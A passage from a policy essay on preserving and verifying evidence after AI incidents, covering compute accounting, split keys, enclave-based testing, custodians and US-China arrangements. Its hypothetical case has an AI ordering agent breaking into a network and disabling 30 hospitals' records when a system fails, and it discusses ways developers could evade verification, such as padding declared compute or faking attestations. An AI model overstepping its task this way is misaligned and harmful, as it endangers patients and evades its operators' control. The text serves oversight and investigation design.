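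For now, replaying sampled segments is the most practical method, and its storage cost is manageable. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, each segment would need a 14-terabyte starting checkpoint and 2 terabytes of final weights, so 300 segments would take up 4.8 petabytes. At the earlier assumed price of $20 per terabyte, that is $96,000 a month. An outsider would have to draw the sample after the developer had committed to the whole run. The developer could then delete the other checkpoints, but until the draw it would have to store every candidate segment, which costs far more. Drawing after each day's training would save most of that space, and the outsider could keep later draws unpredictable by choosing every segment independently, with no fixed total.

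### Checking compute records against declared work

Without relying on the training data, inspectors can use compute records to compare the total work a developer has declared with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Large training runs often reach around 40% of full speed, which would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵, the two figures roughly match. If it declares 2 × 10²⁵, either the run was inefficient, at 26% of full speed, or the chips also did other work.

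These two explanations are hard to tell apart. According to Baker and colleagues, chips may work at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and the software. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who did not know about the repetition might suspect a hidden run half as large as the declared one.

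Power meters help check a developer's declared computing work, though power use also depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. They warn that a developer could hide other work by inflating its declared work, for example by counting the same job twice or adding pointless calculations to the code.

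*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model, without revealing confidential information. The method relies on a property that answering users' requests naturally has and frontier training cannot have.

With errors of this size, compute accounting could reveal a second large training run but not a short one. A developer might change a model's behaviour with a final stage that uses 1% of the original computing, an amount that would fall within the margin of error. To detect such a stage, investigators would do better to examine the job logs, if a cloud company holds them or someone has deposited their hashes.

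The method fails if some chips are undeclared, because an inspector with perfect accounts for ten data centres would still learn nothing about an eleventh. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem for whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, and Shavit wanted to track chips from the factory. These measures target projects that use thousands of chips for months, but running a stolen copy of a finished model takes far fewer. A trillion-parameter model would fit on about 20 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, plus some spare capacity to run it. Neither chip tracking nor satellites are likely to find so few.

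### Splitting the key to sealed evidence

If only one party holds the key to encrypted evidence, that party could lose it, leak it or refuse to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 method can divide a key among five holders so that any three can open the evidence together, while two learn nothing about the key.

It works because three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 6. The developer picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 3, and forms the curve 6 + 2x + 3x². The five holders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 11, 22, 39, 62 and 91. The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

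If the first three holders meet, they see that their numbers rise by 11 and then by 17, so each step is 6 larger than the last. The step before these must have been 5, and subtracting 5 from the first holder's number, 11, gives the key, 6. Any other three holders can find the key by solving three equations. Two holders cannot, because many different parabolas pass through their two points. With ordinary whole numbers, though, two holders could still learn something about the key. The first two, for example, could work out that it is even. Real systems prevent this by using only remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible key equally likely.

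A real key is usually about 32 bytes long, as is each share, while the encrypted weights can be stored on ordinary disks. The arrangement still works if two shares are lost or two holders are dishonest. Three dishonest holders could secretly open the evidence together, and if three shares are lost, nobody can open it.

Even if the key is split, a developer could encrypt the wrong model or hand out shares of a key that doesn't work, and the holders might not discover this until an investigation years later. They should therefore test the shares when they receive them, by opening the file inside a sealed machine and comparing its hash with the one lodged earlier. Investigators should also use a sealed machine when they need the model, because once three holders combine their shares, the computer they use has the entire key, and nobody should be able to copy anything from it.

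### Testing a sealed model in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The processor encrypts the program's memory, calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature to confirm which program ran, which is called attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the test code and data. The hardware then runs the test and publishes a signed result without showing the auditor the weights or the developer the test questions. The result proves which test code ran on which model. After an incident, the model's hash must also match a commitment made at the time of the events, because otherwise the developer could load a better-behaved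 version.

The slowdown is modest when the model fits on one chip. Published tests of language models on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, have generally found slowdowns of less than 10%, mainly from encrypting data on its way into and out of the chip. Models that need many chips may slow down more, because the chips also have to encrypt what they send one another.

Security is the greater worry. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas by measuring timing or power use. In 2025 several university teams also showed that someone with physical access could put a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. They obtained the signing keys from some leading processors. With those keys, an attacker could issue a genuine-looking certificate for a test that never took place. Manufacturers say their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks.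 That may be acceptable for a cloud customer, since few thieves can get into the data centre, but after an AI incident the developer under investigation may own the building and the machine, and so have the access needed for the attack.

Rival governments have a further reason for distrust because one of them may have influence over the company that made the chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that researchers have built sabotaged chips that are almost impossible to recognise even under an electron microscope. Cankaya would instead let each side bring its own computers into a sealed room at the developer's site. Both sets of computers receive the same data and run the same test, and a result leaves the room only if both sets produce it. Simple optical parts, which both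 sides can inspect, keep data flowing in one direction only. Nobody has yet built the complete system, and each side would have to bring enough chips to run a frontier model.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer could prove a committed model's score on a set of test texts without revealing the weights. These proofs are still slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest earlier system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so proving a 500-token answer that way could take five days. Newer systems can prove an entire answer at once, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The proof would show that the model gave the answer, but investigators would still have to judge whether the question was a fair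 test.

### What the answers give away

Even perfect hardware has to release the model's answers, and enough of them can reveal much of what the model has learned. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to about 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the trillion-parameter model's weights, but the risk is greater than that ratio suggests because a competitor needs only the skills its own model lacks.

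Limiting the number of questions weakens the test. The sampling formula applies here too. If a model attacks other computers in one run out of 100, investigators who watch 300 runs have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 40%, so a dangerous model could easily pass.

It would be better to limit how much information leaves the machine. A program inside could carry out all 300 runs and report only whether each one included an attack. Three hundred yes-or-no answers fit into 38 bytes, which is far too little for distillation. But if investigators were free to choose any question, they could still extract a short secret, such as a 256-bit password, by asking about one bit at a time and collecting 256 answers. The two sides therefore need to agree on the tests beforehand and read each other's code.

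Cankaya points out another leak of the same kind. One side's computer could deliberately give a wrong result, so that the two sets disagree and the room releases nothing. Each such failure can leak one bit of information. Cankaya would let the sides agree on how many failures to tolerate before treating them as suspicious.

Short answers also hide mistakes. If a program decides whether a run counted as an attack, investigators outside cannot see where it went wrong. In the Hugging Face inquiry, AI analysts misread some of the transcripts. A few people could enter the sealed room and check the program's verdicts against a random sample of full transcripts, without taking any notes out.

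## Who should hold the evidence and how foreign investigators could examine it

Split keys and sealed test rooms limit what any one party can do with the evidence, but someone still has to own the disks and give investigators access to them. If an incident crosses a border, the choice of custodian also determines which governments can seize the evidence and whether anyone abroad will believe it.

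### Seven possible custodians

The table compares seven options for evidence about a model whose weights are secret. The ratings are rough judgements. "Seizure" includes a government blocking other people's access as well as taking the evidence for itself.

| Custodian | Tampering | Theft | State seizure | Legal reach | Trust abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under a freeze | High risk, unless others hold the hashes | Low risk, since no new copy exists | Home government can take or block it | Strong at home, weak elsewhere | Low |
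| Cloud host | Medium risk | Low to medium risk | Possible where the company or its servers are | Strong in those countries | Low to medium |
| National authority | Medium risk | Medium risk | The state already has it | Strong at home, none elsewhere | Low among rivals |
| Private escrow agent | Low risk | Medium risk | Possible, as for any local company | Contract and local courts | Medium |
| Neutral third country | Low risk | Medium risk | Low risk if a treaty protects the premises | Whatever the treaty provides | Fairly high |
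| International body | Low risk | Medium to high risk | Low risk, because of its immunity | Only through its members | High if both rivals belong |
| Shared keys, evidence on site | Low risk once sealed | Low risk | Host can block or destroy it, but not read it | Depends on enough key holders agreeing | Fairly high |

Most current proposals, including those of Ezell and colleagues and LawAI, leave the evidence with the developer, which is usually the only party that can act within an hour. But foreign investigators then have to trust a company that has the most to lose. If hashes of the files were stored elsewhere, investigators could detect edits but could not recover deleted files.

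*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large AI computing jobs and help to verify what developers report. A cloud company has less reason than the developer to alter a log, unless it has invested in the developer. Foreign governments worry more that US authorities could seize the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control in response to a valid US legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement.

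A national authority could hold the evidence instead of the developer. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a US agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then question the model extensively, examine some of its internals and read the relevant documents. The proposal applies to models after their public release, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If such an agency also stored the evidence, a rival government would assume that the country's intelligence services could read it and that the agency might withhold anything that embarrassed its own country.

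In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with another company, which releases the code to a customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow agent could similarly hold encrypted transcripts under a contract specifying which events would trigger their release. But the agent could not resist an order from its own government, and it would have a reason to favour the developer if the developer paid its fees.

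Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's part of the building without Estonia's consent. A similar "data embassy" could hold AI evidence for several governments. But Estonia and Luxembourg are allies, and it would be harder to find a country that both the United States and China trusted.

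An international body would have stronger legal protection. A 1946 convention, for instance, makes the United Nations' archives inviolable wherever they are. Legal protection does not deter spies, however. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers who had parked beside the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An archive containing several countries' best models would be a much more valuable target.

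With shared keys, the evidence stays in a sealed machine on the developer's premises, and several parties must combine their parts of the key to open it. The closest published design is Cankaya's sealed room, to which each side brings its own computers. The host cannot read the evidence or alter it unnoticed. But it can refuse access to the room, and the evidence could be lost if the building is destroyed in a war, as may have happened to Iran's sealed recordings.

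The best arrangement would probably use different custodians for different evidence. Transcripts take up so little space that a developer could send encrypted copies to two foreign custodians at almost no cost. The weights, which are far more dangerous if leaked, should stay on site under shared keys. Every interested government could hold the hashes.

### What the United States and China have agreed

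Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an arrangement without both countries would miss much of the evidence. The two countries held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were poorly matched, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

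Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, before the talks had produced anything, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the agreement most relevant to incidents. The two governments said they would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear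 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

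The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The published terms of the dialogue, the channel and the November understanding don't require anyone to preserve evidence. But the two governments could agree to send preservation requests through the channel without settling who may read the records. A government that received a request would order the companies named in it to stop deleting matching records, and would confirm within a day that it had done so.

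Such a promise would be useful in a crisis. A government whose hospitals have just lost their computers has to decide quickly whether a rival attacked or an AI agent malfunctioned. If the rival has preserved the logs, it has some way to support its denial later.

A dispute over copying AI models makes deeper cooperation harder. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. American negotiators would probably see a Chinese request to query a sealed model as another chance to copy it, and insist on strict limits on what information could leave the machine.

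### What allied governments can already share

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this route because the EU's AI Office will receive information that could help protect the American public. They note that some American state laws restrict what states may share from assessments of companies' internal use of AI, so the exchange might be lopsided.

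Article 78 does not require anyone to preserve evidence, and Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This rule is sensible for routine supervision, but a European regulator that had closed its own inquiry might have to delete transcripts that a Japanese investigator was about to request. A confidentiality arrangement could reduce this risk by requiring regulators to consult their foreign partners before closing an inquiry.

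Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes have tested models together, so they have some common methods and could supply technical experts for an investigation. China was not a founding member. The network cannot compel companies to act, and its founding mission does not include preserving evidence.

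Criminal law comes closer to a cross-border preservation duty. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, lets one member ask another to preserve stored computer data quickly, before formally requesting access to it. Under Article 29, the data must then be preserved for at least 60 days. Each member must also keep a contact point available around the clock. The United States and Brazil are members. China is not, but it has signed a newer UN cybercrime convention, which contains a similar provision and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

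These treaties serve criminal investigations, so they suit a deliberate attack better than an accident. They cover existing data, which would include a transcript or a copy of the weights, but they do not provide for running a sealed model to see what it does.

### Proposals for an international investigator

Published proposals for an international AI authority mostly aim to prevent dangerous development and treat incidents as a side issue. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI that could inspect systems and require audits. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries' rules for AI companies. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025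 draft treaty would create a technical body that could carry out challenge inspections to enforce limits on AI training.

An incident investigator could be much smaller than any of these. It would need permanent technical staff, a secure place for hashes and encrypted transcripts, and a list of events that would automatically involve it. It would not license models or limit training, so governments that opposed such controls could still join.

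Accascina, writing on CircleID, suggests roles for the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and the International Telecommunication Union. They would help define incidents and spread the lessons, without access to confidential reports. None of the three has inspectors who could examine a model. He also warns against adding international legitimacy later, and cites ICANN, the body that manages internet names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government paper, and the United States kept its oversight role until 2016.

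China would probably prefer a UN body. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the UN's central role in AI governance on 28 September, according to Xinhua. The Trump administration would probably resist one, given the president's opposition to global regulation, and China does not belong to the OECD. A more realistic start might be a standing list of investigators whom both governments had approved in advance, with a small secretariat in a third country. The two governments could then assemble a team for each incident without first agreeing on a permanent institution.

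### An attack on Brazilian hospitals

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model, keeps its weights secret and serves foreign customers from rented servers in Virginia. A Brazilian medical supplier uses the model as an agent to place orders. When the ordering system fails, the agent breaks into the network behind it and disables the records of 30 hospitals. The hospitals' logs lead investigators to the servers in Virginia, where the agent's transcripts are kept, but the training records are in China.

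American officials might suspect that the Chinese developer had planted the behaviour. Chinese officials might answer that the Americans, who control the building, had altered the logs or the model. Brazil could not test either claim with the hospitals' logs alone. It would be much better placed if the developer had been depositing hourly hashes of its logs, and a hash of the model, with a laboratory in Switzerland. The hashes would protect the American host and the Chinese developer from each other's accusations, so both would have a reason to accept the arrangement in advance.

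Brazil would lead the investigation as the country where the harm occurred, and China and the United States could each send an accredited representative, as in aviation. Brazil would ask the United States to preserve the disks under the Budapest Convention, but would need a separate agreement with China. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so the developer would need approval to volunteer its training records to Brazilian prosecutors.

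The parties would also need to agree beforehand who could open the sealed evidence. Suppose the Chinese developer, a Chinese authority, an American authority, a Brazilian authority and the Swiss laboratory each hold one part of the key. If any three can open the evidence, the American, Brazilian and Swiss holders can do so over Chinese objections, and China would be unlikely to accept that for the weights. If it takes four, the two Chinese holders can together block access to everything. The parties could compromise by using separate keys, requiring three holders to open the transcripts and four to open the weights. China could then stop investigators from running the model, but not from reading what the agent had done.

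### Access in rising steps

Investigators could begin with the least intrusive kind of access and ask for more only if an important question remained open.

| Step | What it could settle | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary, with hashes | Which model ran, when and for which customer | That the model exists and where it was running |
| Transcripts, with a neutral reviewer checking the redactions | What the agent did, and whether anyone told it to attack | Attack methods, customers' data and clues to how the developer trained the model |
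| Questions put to the sealed model | Whether the model tends to break in when an ordering system fails | Some of its skills, through its answers |
| Examination on site | Whether training had rewarded break-ins, and what staff knew | Training methods and unrelated projects, which visitors could remember |

A summary might be enough if the damage was small and the supplier accepted responsibility. Brazil could check the times in the summary against the hospitals' logs, but would have to trust the developer's account of everything else.

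At the second step, the developer would give the neutral reviewer both the full transcripts and the redacted ones. The reviewer would check what had been removed and overrule any redaction that served only to hide embarrassing facts. If there were thousands of redactions, the reviewer could check a random sample. Brazil could probably learn at this step whether the supplier had instructed the agent to attack, and whether the agent had understood it was inside a hospital's network.

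The sealed test would help settle the argument between China and the United States. Engineers would build a copy of the ordering system that was attacked and run the model on it 300 times inside the sealed machine. If the model broke in during 40 runs, the developer could hardly claim that altered logs explained the evidence against it. If the model never broke in, the dispute would remain open, because the copy might lack whatever triggered the original attack.

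Investigators would visit the developer in China only if they still needed to know why the model behaved as it did. Brazilian and Swiss experts could examine the training records under managed access, while the Americans stayed outside. Comparing several checkpoints might show when the behaviour first appeared. The visitors would also need to interview staff, because the records might not show whether anyone had noticed a warning.

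Nobody would receive a copy of the weights at any step. The copy on the Virginia servers would need particular protection, because a rival government could otherwise obtain it through a US court order. If a laboratory invented a better method of examining models in 2030, the ban on copying would prevent it from using that method on this model on its own premises. The developer would therefore have to keep the sealed copy available for return visits.

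### When a government refuses

Governments are most likely to refuse access when the evidence would hurt them most, as Iran did with its military records after Flight 752. An agreement on AI could not force a government to let investigators into a laboratory, but it could reduce the damage from a refusal by ensuring that some evidence was already held in other countries. In the Brazilian case, a refusal by China would keep investigators from the training records, but not from the hospitals' logs, the transcripts in Virginia or the hashes in Switzerland.

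An agreement could also specify what investigators may conclude from a refusal. International courts have been cautious about this. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice said that a country without access to evidence on another's territory could rely more freely on inference. Yet when Britain refused to produce its naval orders, citing secrecy, the court did not hold the refusal against it. Trade law goes further in certain disputes over subsidies, where a World Trade Organization panel "should draw adverse inferences" if a party does not cooperate in gathering information.

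A refusal is strong evidence only if innocent parties usually cooperate. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that the developer's training caused the break-in. The figures below are invented, and the last column gives their revised chance after the developer refuses access.

| Refusal rate if training was the cause | Refusal rate if it was not | Chance that training was the cause, after a refusal |
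|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% |

In the first row, nearly everyone refuses because access would expose trade secrets, so a refusal reveals almost nothing. In the last row, secrets are well protected, so most innocent parties no longer have a reason to refuse. Negotiators should therefore settle the rules on confidentiality and refusal together, because each depends on the other.

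The agreed inference should be narrow. If China withheld the training records, investigators could presume that training had contributed to the break-in, which might affect who compensated the hospitals. They should not presume that the Chinese government had ordered an attack. Before investigators draw the inference, a country should also be able to answer their question by other means, as chemical weapons rules allow. With those limits, an agreed inference could work reasonably well for compensation and access to foreign markets. It would have little effect on a powerful government willing to ignore the finding, and few countries could afford to ban goods from China or the United States in response.

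A government could also avoid an open refusal by calling everything secret. The neutral reviewer could expose exaggerated claims about trade secrets by reading the withheld text, but would be less useful for claims about national security, since few governments would show classified material to a foreign reviewer. Governments could at least list each item they withheld and lodge a hash of it. Investigators could then treat a very long list as a refusal, and a later government could release the items and prove that nobody had changed them.

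Military systems would almost certainly be exempt. The EU AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US-China understanding that Bessent described does not provide for inspections. There is no convincing way to close this gap, but an agreement could stop a government from relabelling a civilian model as military after an incident. Each government would lodge a hash tree of its exempt systems in advance. To claim the exemption for a model, it would have to prove that the model was in the tree, which it could do without revealing the other systems.

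A government might still choose to preserve its military logs under its own seal. If one of its systems disabled a foreign hospital by mistake, those logs could be its best evidence that it had not intended an attack.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise a different problem because no single custodian controls them. Brookings lists the approach to such models among the issues the US-China dialogue needs to address. These models are easier to investigate in one respect, because Brazilian experts could download the model and test it at home without China's permission and with no secret weights to protect. But the person who ran the agent might have modified the model first, and any transcripts would be on that person's own or rented machines. If the agent had run on private hardware that its owner then wiped, no custody rule would help, and investigators would have little beyond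 the hospitals' logs.
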